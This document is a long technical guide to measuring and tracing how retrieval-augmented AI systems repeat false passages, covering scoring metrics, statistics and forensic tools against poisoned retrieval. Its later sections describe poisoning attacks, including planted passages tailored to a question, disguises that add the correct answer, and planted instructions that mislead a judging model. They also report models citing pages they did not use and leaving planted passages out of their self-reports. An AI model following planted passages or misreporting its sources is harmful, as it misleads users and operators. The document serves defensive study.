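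GPT-4o's override rate of 0.568 overstates the effect of the false passages. The model gave 42 wrong answers with them, but it also gave 28 with clean passages, so the net increase is 14, or 19% of the 74 questions. For Llama the net increase is 7. Llama's override rate falls by one question at the last increase in the share of false passages, although Yigit-Sert writes that the rate rises steadily with that share in both models.

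Nobody checked the clean passages by hand. Yigit-Sert says they may contain noise or incomplete evidence, and some may not have contained the answer. A few of the 28 errors could also have arisen because each question was selected using only one closed-book answer. Rerunning the questions closed-book and checking the clean passages by hand would have separated these causes.

The study can't provide an adoption rate either. Llama could contradict the correct answer in any way, so three false passages for the same question might support three different false answers.

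### Confidence in wrong answers

Yigit-Sert also rated each answer's wording as 0 for uncertain or hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for definite. Her measure of confidence inflation is the average rating of overridden answers in a given arm minus the average in the clean arm. With three false passages, it was 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama, which are very large differences given that the maximum is 2.

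Because no average can exceed 2, these figures also imply that GPT-4o's 28 errors with clean passages averaged at most 0.39, or 11 points in total. At least 17 of them therefore scored zero. Most of the 28 were hedges or non-answers, which the study counts as incorrect if they don't express the correct fact.

By the same arithmetic, at least 34 of the 42 errors with false passages scored above zero. Wrong answers without hedging therefore rose from at most 11 to at least 34, a much larger change than the net 14 suggests. This assumes that the averages cover the same 28 and 42 answers, as the paper's formula says. (The published figures for one false passage in three can't come from whole-number ratings of the answers in the table, so some averages may cover other answers.)

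Confidence inflation compares different questions in each arm, because the wrong answers differ between arms. Adding firm errors to a small group of hedged ones can raise it, even if the hedged ones don't change. Reporting the share of all questions that received a firm wrong answer avoids this problem. In the ten-answer example, four wrong answers scored 2 with false passages, so the share is 40%.

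### Why faithfulness scores miss the failure

Many developers monitor their systems with a faithfulness score, which compares an answer only with its passages. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the formula used by RAGAS, a popular evaluation tool:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the passages support / all claims in the answer

An assistant that repeats the travel blog's wrong year, 1923, scores 1 out of 1, while one that gives the correct year, 1932, despite the blog scores 0. Anyone using this score to choose between them would pick the assistant that repeats the error.

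An assistant that declines to answer can also lose marks. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study of questions that the supplied text only partly answers, found that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. The study doesn't consider this a flaw, since RAGAS measures whether a response stays within its context, but the score is therefore unsuitable where the assistant should decline to answer.

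Other tools define faithfulness differently. DeepEval checks for claims that contradict the passages, so an answer without passages has nothing to contradict. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the system scored 0.978 for faithfulness with no passages and between 0.893 and 0.902 with them. The study calls the 0.978 a measurement artefact.

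Fasolino used a simpler score in an earlier study and ran into a related problem. He counted an answer as unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages the model had received. Those passages included the falsehoods, so an answer that copied one looked well supported. He also counted every abstention as supported. As the corruption increased, the share of unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2%, but much of this apparent improvement came from the model abstaining more often.

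A faithfulness score is still useful for finding claims that the model invented. To detect falsehoods that the model repeated from the passages, the tester needs a second check that doesn't rely on those passages.

### String matching

The simplest way to grade a short answer is to search it for the correct word. Suppose a retrieved passage falsely says that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and the model is asked where the tower stands. A program that marks any answer containing "Paris" as correct would also accept "Madrid, not Paris". Searching for the false value instead would count "Paris, not Madrid as the passage states" as adoption, even though the model rejected the falsehood.

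The bias also depends on how the tester made the false passage. If the tester replaced "Paris" with "Madrid", a model that copies the passage fails a simple word search for the correct answer. But if the tester inserted "not", the copied sentence still contains "Paris", so the model passes even though its answer is false. Comparing the two kinds of edit this way would make negation look less harmful than it is.

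Fasolino's newer program first checks for abstention, then classifies answers to yes-or-no questions as yes or no. For other questions, it accepts the correct word only if no negation applies to it. *DRNoise* avoids some of the difficulty by making the model put its final answer in a separate field. Its grader standardises dates, capital letters and punctuation, and marks an answer right only if it matches the correct value and not the planted one.

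Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice for measuring adoption, however good the grader is. If the right answer is yes, the only wrong answer, no, is also the planted one, so a model that misread a true passage gets the same score as one that followed the false passage. When a question has many possible answers, a wrong answer is much less likely to match the planted one by chance.

### Abstentions

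Counting abstentions as safe can hide answers that repeat a falsehood. Fasolino found that 57.6% of the answers containing a planted falsehood also said there was not enough information. Someone who reads "The passage says Madrid, but there is not enough information" may still remember Madrid. Adoption and abstention therefore need separate labels, and an answer can have both.

Abstaining also loses correct answers when the passages are sound. *Trust or Abstain?* scores a correct answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, then averages the scores over all questions. The ten-answer system scores 0.5 with clean passages and −0.3 with false ones. A system that always abstained would score 0, which is better than this system's score with false passages but worse than its score with clean ones.

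The equal weights are a choice. Someone checking a drug dose would want a larger penalty for wrong answers, while someone brainstorming might want a smaller one. Reporting the abstention rate in every arm lets readers apply their own weights. It also shows when a system looks robust only because it rarely answers.

### Using a model as judge

Language models can grade answers that differ in wording from the reference answer, but a judge model also contains knowledge of its own. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, with instructions to grade the candidate against the reference. They then replaced the true reference with a false one. A judge that followed its instructions would accept candidates that matched the false reference.

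Half the candidates matched the reference, so guessing would give about 50%. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. With more plausible false references, it fell only to 77.1%. The judges made their worst errors when the candidate gave the same false answer as the reference, which they often marked as incorrect. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

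This matters most for measuring adoption. If the planted year is 1923, the judge has to count an answer of 1923 as a match, even if its training data gives the bridge's true opening year, 1932. A judge that rejects the match will undercount adoption. Tests that use altered facts or recent events have the same problem, because their reference answers may contradict the judge's training data.

*Task Matters* also found that GPT-4o rejected answers that matched the context but were false. It suggests that stronger models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2's own answers got much worse when the context conflicted with what it had learned. But when Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 directly, its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of their four datasets. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B also did much better than the non-reasoning one. The problem seems much smaller in recent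 reasoning models, but a cheap model used as a judge may still have it.

Changing the judge can also change which system looks better. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small Claude Haiku model found added claims in 25% of its own answers and 26% of a Llama model's. A stronger judge found them in 56% of Haiku's answers and 41% of Llama's. Most of the change probably came from Haiku being lenient overall, but the larger change for its own answers is consistent with some self-preference.

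One way to limit these problems is to show the judge the true and planted values in random order, without saying which is which, and ask which one the answer asserts. People should still label a sample from every arm, because a judge that works well on clean answers may fail on false ones.

### Long answers

A long answer can repeat one falsehood among many true statements, so marking the whole answer right or wrong doesn't show which statements are false. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) have one model split the answer into short factual claims, then check each claim against a correct reference answer and against the passages. Here is an invented answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, written from passages that include the travel blog.

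| Claim in the answer | True? | In the passages? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge crosses Sydney Harbour | Yes | Yes |
| It is a steel arch | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1923 | No | Yes |
| It had been open for 16 years when the Second World War began | No | No |
| It carries trains as well as cars | Yes | No |

Faithfulness is 3 out of 5, because the passages support three of the claims. The figure that matters here is the share of claims that are supported but false:

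supported-but-false rate = claims that are false and supported by a passage / all claims

This is 1 out of 5. Ru and colleagues call this measure noise sensitivity and report it in two parts, depending on whether the passage that supports the wrong claim also contains part of the correct answer. A test of misleading passages should add the two parts, since a misleading passage may contain some true information. Wrong claims that no passage supports count as hallucination.

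The claim about the war counts as a hallucination even though it follows from the blog's false date. Removing the blog would probably correct both errors. The supported-but-false rate can therefore leave out further errors that a false passage causes. Comparing the total number of false claims in the clean and false arms helps to detect them.

Reporting errors as a percentage of claims can also make a serious error look small. One wrong opening date in an answer with 40 claims gives an error rate of 2.5%, even if the date was all the user asked for. It helps to report the share of answers with at least one false claim that the retrieved passages support, and to check separately for the planted claim.

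RAGChecker marks a claim incorrect if the reference answer doesn't contain it, so a true claim can be scored as incorrect. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) applied RAGChecker to questions about the EU's data protection regulation. With keyword search and GPT-5, 90.9% of the claims were faithful to the retrieved text, but only 49.6% counted as correct. The retrieved text supported nearly all the rest. That text was the regulation itself, so many of the claims marked incorrect may have been true details that the short reference answer left out.

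To avoid this, a tester can check claims against outside sources. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence against false passages, used a tool called VeriScore to search the web for each claim and judge it from the results. The judge had no access to the generator's passages, so false ones couldn't influence the grading directly. Two people who checked 150 of the labels agreed 87% of the time. But a search for a popular myth may return pages that repeat it.

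Automatic checkers are also poor at recognising contradictions. When Das and colleagues compared one with a legal expert's labels, it found 1 of 7 contradictory claims about the data protection regulation and 8 of 24 about Luxembourg's civil code. Most of the claims it flagged as contradictions were not contradictions. The samples are very small, but a person should still read the claims about any planted fact. Splitting answers into claims was more reliable, with 87% or 98% of the extracted claims valid, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

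### How certain the numbers are

An override rate from 74 questions is only an estimate of the rate on similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion p from n independent questions as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For GPT-4o with three false passages, p is 0.568 and n is 74, so the standard error is 0.058. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, from 46% to 68%. The software package *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), written for these calculations, includes the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Here the Wilson interval is 45% to 67%. If a system adopts no falsehoods in 20 questions, the simple formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%.

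The Wilson interval for the clean arm's 28 errors is 28% to 49%, which overlaps the interval for false passages. The overlap doesn't mean the difference could easily be chance, because both arms used the same questions and should be compared by how the result for each question changed.

McNemar's test does this. Let b be the number of questions that were right with clean passages and wrong with false ones, and c the number that changed the other way. If the false passages made no difference, each changed question would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

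p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

In Fasolino's faulty baseline, b was 14 and c was 1, so p = 2 × (1 + 15) / 2¹⁵, or about 0.001. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because some runs repeated the same question. Chandrahas's package uses this exact calculation when fewer than 25 questions change, and an approximation otherwise.

Yigit-Sert doesn't report b and c. Her Cochran's Q test finds that GPT-4o's accuracy differs somewhere among the four sets of passages (p = 0.004), but it doesn't compare the clean and all-false arms directly. The difference between those two arms' scores fixes b − c at 14, but b could be anything from 14 to 42. The table shows how much the value of b matters.

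| Newly wrong (b) | Newly right (c) | McNemar p-value | 95% interval for the increase in override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0.0001 | 10 to 28 points |
| 28 | 14 | 0.04 | 2 to 36 points |
| 42 | 28 | 0.12 | −3 to 41 points |

The intervals use the paired standard error, √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The last row is unlikely, since it would require false passages to correct every error in the clean arm. But the published rates alone aren't enough to tell whether the evidence for the net 14 is strong or marginal. Readers also need the two counts, b and c.

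These formulas assume that each question appears once. Suppose a tester asks 74 questions in four wordings each and treats the 296 answers as independent. The standard error appears to halve, from 0.058 to 0.029. But if all four wordings of a question always give the same result, the extra answers add no information and the true standard error is still 0.058. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times larger on one reading-comprehension test.

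Resampling by question solves this. A program draws questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. Each time it draws a question, it takes all of that question's runs, wordings and passages. It then recalculates the measure, including the denominator, and repeats all this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

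Extra runs reduce the randomness in each answer, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

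Adding questions doesn't have that limit, but it narrows the interval slowly. Halving GPT-4o's interval, from about ±11 points to about ±5.5, would take roughly 300 questions that the model can answer correctly on its own.

A test with several models, arms and measures also produces many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Holm's correction requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Chandrahas applied it to published scores for nine models on a test of 14,042 questions, and 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired analysis might have separated some of those models. The safest approach is to choose one main measure and one main comparison before running the test.

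## Tracing a wrong answer back to the passage that caused it

To find out why an assistant wrongly told a user that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, the operator has to recreate the prompt that produced the answer, change the passages and see when the answer changes. An override rate isn't enough, because it only measures how often false passages displace correct answers.

### What to log in advance

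An operator can rerun a prompt only if the system saved it. For each question, Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, log the ranked list of retrieved passages, the passages that entered the prompt, the full prompt, the answer, and each passage's position in the prompt. Recording which passages entered the prompt matters because a system may retrieve ten and use only five, and the unused ones can't have supplied the error. With the positions, a program can blank out one passage and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

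Other details worth saving are the model version, the sampling settings, earlier turns of the conversation, any rewritten form of the question, and the web address and retrieval time of each passage. The log should hold each passage's text as well as a link, because the travel blog may have corrected its date by the time someone complains. For a search agent, the log also needs every query the agent issued and every page it opened.

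### The procedure

Suppose a user reports the answer 1923, and the log shows a prompt with five passages.

1. Recover the saved prompt and rerun it unchanged at least ten times, with the original settings.
2. Ask the same question with no passages, the same number of times.
3. Read all five passages and mark each one that states or implies the false claim.
4. Remove all the marked passages together and rerun.
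5. Put the marked passages back one at a time and rerun with each.
6. As a control, remove an unmarked passage of similar length and rerun.
7. Check the claim against a reliable source.

In an invented set of results, the model gives the wrong year, 1923, in 9 of 10 runs with the unchanged prompt, and answers 1932 every time without passages. The travel blog and a hotel's page inviting guests to the bridge's centenary in 2023 both cause the error. A search for "1923" would have missed the hotel's page. When both pages are removed, the model never answers 1923. It does so again in 9 of 10 runs when only the blog is restored, and in 8 of 10 when only the hotel's page is restored. Removing a ferry timetable changes nothing. Either page is enough to cause the error, so removing just one wouldn't fix it.

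How often the false answer appears in the step 1 reruns determines how much evidence the later steps can provide. If the unchanged prompt produces the false answer 90% of the time, and ten runs after a removal all avoid it, that is very unlikely to be luck. If the false answer appears only 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten runs in a row would avoid it even if the removal had no effect.

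The closed-book runs in step 2 show whether the model would have said 1923 anyway. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a similar check in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They delete every suspicious passage and ask the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that planted text didn't cause it.

Removing a passage also shortens the prompt, moves the other passages and takes away any true information the passage contained. Blanking out only the date avoids most of these changes. If the answer changes when the blog reads "The bridge opened in ____", the date itself caused the wrong answer. A blank is unusual text that can also affect the answer, though, so both methods are worth trying when the result matters.

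### Retrieval, reading or source quality

Removing a passage can correct an answer even when the passage is true, because the generator may have misread it. An operator who knows which passages matter therefore still has to work out what went wrong. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, divide errors into 16 types across four stages: splitting documents into pieces, retrieving the pieces, reranking them (reordering them with another model and keeping the best) and generating the answer. Their classification excludes faults in the documents and adversarial inputs, so anyone tracing false passages has to add a category for source quality.

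The three stages before generation can count as one category here, since each can keep the right text out of the prompt. The retrieval and reading examples in the table come from Leung and colleagues.

| What the trace shows | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The right text is in the index but not in the prompt | Retrieval | A passage about typhoons in the Philippines says only "the country", so the search misses it |
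| The prompt contains the facts, but the answer misreports them | Reading | A company cut its liabilities by $30 million, but the generator adds two figures and reports $50 million |
| A passage in the prompt states the false answer | Source quality | The travel blog gives 1923 |
| No passage states the false answer, and the model also gives it closed-book | Parametric knowledge | The model says 1930 with or without passages |

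One error can have several causes. If the index also held an accurate page about the bridge but the search missed it, the 1923 answer involves both a bad source and a retrieval failure, and fixing either might be enough to correct it.

Leung and colleagues also built a program that assigns errors to stages. It first checks whether the generator received enough of the relevant text to answer. If so, it attributes the error to the generator. Otherwise it works backwards through reranking, retrieval and splitting. Its result matched the stage chosen by human annotators for 57.8% of 377 confirmed errors. It attributed 122 of those errors to the generator, but the annotators agreed in only 62 cases and attributed 40 of the others to retrieval.

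This program would be even less reliable if a retrieved passage were false. It would attribute the error to the generator if the prompt held an accurate page as well as the blog, and to an earlier stage if the accurate page was missing. Neither label would identify the blog as the source of the error.

### Scoring passages automatically

Reading five passages takes a few minutes, but a prompt may contain a hundred sentences, and an operator may have thousands of answers to check. Attribution methods automate this check by changing the prompt and measuring the probability of the original answer, which gives a score for each passage or sentence. For each changed prompt, a program feeds the model the original answer and computes its probability in one pass, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer. In a long answer, the program can measure the probability of a single statement, such as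 the date, given the part of the answer before it.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time:

score of passage i = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

Removing each of n passages in turn takes n + 1 passes through the model, one for the full prompt and one for each removal. A prompt with ten passages needs 11 passes, but scoring each of 98 sentences this way needs 99.

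*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out needs. One is to reuse stored calculations when prompts begin with the same text, because the model's calculations for that text are identical. In theory this saves about half the work, and in practice it made the method 1.6 times faster.

Their system can also score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the most important ones. With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, plain leave-one-out needs 51 passes. Scoring the paragraphs takes 11, and scoring the sentences in the two highest-scoring ones takes another 11 on a prompt one fifth as long. This works because a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97 in their test.

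Using a small model to score a large model's answer saves the most computation. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. With the shortcuts combined, AttriBoT can run more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out. At that speed, its average precision at finding the sentences people had marked as important fell by only 10%. But AttriBoT is designed mainly to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so it also reproduces their errors.

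Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead. For each trial, the program keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability, then records the probability p that the model gives the original answer. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1 and are therefore awkward to fit with a straight line. It then fits a linear model:

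predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. LASSO fits the weights by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. It also allows the method to work with fewer trials than there are sentences. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

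ContextCite needs 32 to 256 passes, depending on how precise the scores have to be. That is more than leave-one-out needs for ten passages, but it can be much less than leave-one-out needs for hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They checked how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 passes, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives they tried. They also planted instructions in the text to make the model give a particular response, and ContextCite ranked the planted instructions first more than 95% of the time.

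All three methods need the probability of a fixed answer, which many commercial providers don't return. The operator can score the answer with an open model instead, as AttriBoT does with its small models, or rerun each prompt many times and count how often the false answer appears.

### Two passages with the same falsehood

These methods differ most when passages repeat the same claim. Suppose the blog and the hotel's page both lead the model to output 1923, with the probabilities below.

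| Passages in the prompt | Probability of 1923 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Blog only | 0.93 | 2.59 |
| Hotel page only | 0.93 | 2.59 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Leave-one-out compares the first row with each of the next two. Removing either page lowers the log-odds from 2.94 to 2.59, a drop of about 0.36 (only 0.02 on the log-probability scale in the formula above). Each page looks almost harmless, but removing both lowers the log-odds by 5.14. The two individual scores add up to 0.72, or 14% of the joint effect.

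Each score correctly measures how much the false answer would weaken if the operator removed that page and kept the other. The scores are misleading as a measure of responsibility, because the model still gives the false answer when either page remains. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an exact duplicate of a supporting sentence gets a score of zero.

A linear fit also uses the last row. With no penalty and all four combinations, each weight is the average of the page's effect when the other page is present and its effect when the other is absent:

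w = ½ × [(2.94 − 2.59) + (2.59 + 2.20)] ≈ 2.57

Each page now gets half of the joint effect, which makes both look important. ContextCite's penalty would shrink the weights somewhat, but equally.

The linear model still fits poorly. It predicts a probability of 0.98 with both pages, 0.81 with one and 0.25 with neither. Because it can only add effects together, it can't represent a second page that adds almost nothing once the first is there.

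With more copies, the fit also starts to fail. Suppose five pages give 1923, and the false answer has a probability of 0.93 when at least one is present and 0.10 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each page a score of zero. A page makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one sixteenth of the combinations, so the linear fit gives each page one sixteenth of the 4.78 difference in log-odds, or about 0.30. Only 1 combination in 32 lacks all five pages. If ContextCite draws 32 random combinations, there is a 36% chance that all of them include at least one of these pages, leaving no measurement of the false answer's probability without the falsehood in the context.

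Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle duplicates better. They average a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. The pages share the whole effect equally, so each of two pages again gets 2.57, and each of five gets 0.96. But an exact calculation needs one pass for every combination of passages, or 1,024 passes for ten passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds this feasible only for small numbers of documents, and notes that the method assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic when a search returns overlapping ones.

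Removing every passage that makes the claim, as in step 4 of the procedure, avoids the problem and needs only one changed prompt, but a person or another model has to read the passages first.

The published results are consistent with this weakness. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), an attacker planted five passages for each question. Across nine attacks, ContextCite correctly classified 64% to 76% of passages as planted or not planted, and AttriBoT 53% to 69%. ContextCite's score of more than 95% came from a different task, ranking a planted instruction first, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Repeated falsehoods probably still account for part of the gap.

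*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removal methods identify the source of a claim in an answer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing all the passages at once scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 trials per claim, scored 0.51. According to the paper, a model can often produce the same value from its remaining passages or from memory, so removal hardly lowers the value's probability, whichever source the model used. The closed-book run in step 2 checks whether the model can produce the value from memory.

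### Systems that look for planted text

For deliberate attacks, security researchers have built systems that aim to find every planted passage behind a reported error so that the operator can delete it. RAGForensics, the system from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks*, retrieves the top five passages for the reported question. It then uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. It deletes the passages the model flags and searches again, repeating until it has five unflagged passages. It has to search again because each deletion brings another passage into the top five, and that passage may also be false.

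Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three datasets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted passages per question. It correctly classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the attacker disguised planted passages by adding either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer.

RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a chosen one, because the reported answer then gives too little information about which passages to look for. It also fails on attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested four such attacks on two datasets, it missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages. They attribute this to instructions in the passages misleading the judging model.

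Their own system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's assessment of each passage. It ranks the whole database by similarity to the question, then runs the generator on successive blocks of five passages and checks whether the wrong answer appears. It stops once half the blocks tested so far have failed to reproduce the error. If the top block reproduces it and the next one doesn't, the search ends after ten passages.

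RAGOrigin then gives each of these passages three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a small model predict the question, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them. Finally, it clusters the passages into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as planted.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues used 100 successful attacks of each kind per dataset. On the two datasets they report in most detail, RAGOrigin classified at least 97% of passages correctly under all nine main attacks, including the ones that cause refusals. After the operator deleted the passages RAGOrigin had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing one error took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent. Checking only the top five passages missed up to 80% of the planted ones.

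These results come from errors that the researchers knew an attack had caused. The clustering step always produces two groups, so on an ordinary mistake RAGOrigin could label passages as planted when none were. Similarity to the question is also a much better clue in an attack, because attackers write planted passages to match one question, and some paste the question in. In ordinary use, a page with the wrong date may match the question no better than a page with the right one. Neither system has been shown to trace mistakes like the travel blog's.

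RAGCharacter, the system in *Needle-in-RAG*, searches only the saved prompt for the exact words that caused the wrong answer. It first masks the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and reruns the generator. If the error persists, it masks up to five passages one at a time and picks the one whose masking weakens the error most. It then tests up to five sentences and up to twelve shorter spans within that passage, and halves the best candidate up to six times. If the error is still there, it keeps the mask in place and starts another round, with a default limit of three rounds. A full round takes roughly 30 model calls, though the first masking step often needs only one.

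Cui and Liu tested it on two datasets, five attacks and six models. They compared the characters it reported with those the attacker had planted, using F1, which penalises both missed and extra text (1 is perfect). The average F1 for each attack ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries with noisier search results. Cui and Liu also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to report spans, and these versions scored between 0.28 and 0.82 on the four open models.

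The high scores are weaker evidence about cause than they appear, because they cover only one of the two spans RAGCharacter produces. That span is found by matching the text of the wrong answer, while the other is found by masking and rerunning. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their reliance on matching may favour attacks that state the false answer outright. The hotel's centenary invitation would be harder to find this way because it never mentions 1923.

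Duplicates are a problem here too, because masking one of two false passages may leave the answer unchanged, and three rounds might not be enough for five copies. There is also little evidence about newer models, because GPT-5-mini, the most recent one tested, mostly abstained and gave a traceable false answer in only 3% to 10% of cases.

### Why citations don't show the cause

Many assistants print links beside their answers. A linked source can support a statement even if the model got the statement from somewhere else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and a search for causes contributive attribution. For example, the assistant might take 1923 from the blog but cite an official page that mentions 1923 as the year construction began. Someone who followed the link would conclude that the generator had misread a true page, and the blog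 would stay in the index.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model already has an answer and attaches a passage that seems to fit. The paper found that up to 57% of citations didn't reflect use of the cited document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing test method and found a lower rate, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Even at that rate, an operator who relied on citations would often investigate the wrong page.

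Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. Two of them gave unfaithful citations about as often as the model they were trained from, and the third gave them slightly more often. This makes sense because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on which page the agent cites.

Asking the model which passages it used is not reliable either. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with RAGForensics and found that, for attacks that planted false statements, the model left out 17% to 33% of the planted passages. Each question had five planted passages, so some of the omitted ones may have had little influence. But an operator who deleted only the passages the model named would leave false text behind.

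Researchers with access to a model's parameters can measure its attention to each passage, but this method is unreliable. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, total attention did nearly as well as ContextCite in Llama 3 8B but quite poorly in Phi-3-mini. Citations, explanations and attention can all suggest which passages to remove first, but confirming that the answer depended on them requires rerunning the prompt without them.

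### From the passage to its source and copies

Deleting the travel blog from the index may not correct the answer. If a copy of the same sentence ranked sixth in a system that uses five passages, the next search will bring it into the prompt. Zhang, Xin and colleagues give this as the reason for searching beyond the top results. RAGCharacter can't detect the copy, because it replays the saved prompt without searching again.

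The operator therefore needs to trace the claim from the passage back to its source. The logged web address leads to the page, and comparing the page with the saved text shows whether it has changed. The page may name its source or link to it. If it doesn't, searching the index and the web for an unusual phrase from the passage may turn up pages with the same wording. A shared mistake in an unrelated detail, such as a misspelt name, is good evidence that one page copied another. Publication dates help show which page came first, but sites sometimes change them.

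The operator also needs to search for the claim in other words, because a copy may paraphrase it. The last test is to exclude all the listed pages, run the search again and generate a new answer. If the answer is still 1923, the new prompt will show which page the list missed. RAGForensics runs this same loop automatically.

The remedy depends on where the false claim began. The operator can correct an error in its own documents and rebuild the index. But if the claim came from a tourist board's press release that twenty sites reprinted, a correction from the board won't change the reprints, and the operator may have to block them or add an accurate page.

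Copies also make tracing methods harder to evaluate. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long illustrated documents, points out that the same fact often appears in several places, while many tests accept only one as correct. If a tracing method returns the hotel's page when the answer key lists the blog, it hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so the key should include every passage that makes the claim.

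None of these methods can score a page that the search didn't return. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that attribution can't distinguish a useless document from one that never entered the prompt. It proposes giving every document in a pool a known chance of entering, so the operator can estimate the value of documents the search usually leaves out. A simpler test for a single error is to add an accurate page about the bridge to the saved prompt, keep the blog, and rerun it. If the answer changes to 1932, better retrieval could have prevented the error even with the false page still in the index.

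## Whether models recognise and reject false passages

Someone has already read the wrong date by the time an operator traces it to the travel blog. A model that rejected the blog's date would prevent this, but it would have to detect that 1923 conflicts with its parametric knowledge or another passage, identify 1932 as correct, and base its answer on that. A model can fail at any of these steps. It might copy 1923 with no sign of a conflict, mention both years and choose the wrong one, or write that the blog looks mistaken and still answer 1923.

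The final answer alone can't show which ability failed, or whether a correct answer involved any of them. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, with a passage that repeats this myth. A model that answers no may have recognised the falsehood, or it may have ignored the passage, in which case it would probably ignore a true one too.

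### Graded errors and the model's confidence

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early test of this kind, scored only the answers but varied how wrong the passage was. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with one excerpt containing the answer. Wu, Wu and Zou altered the excerpts to different degrees by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with a near match, an invented name or a comical one (Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface).

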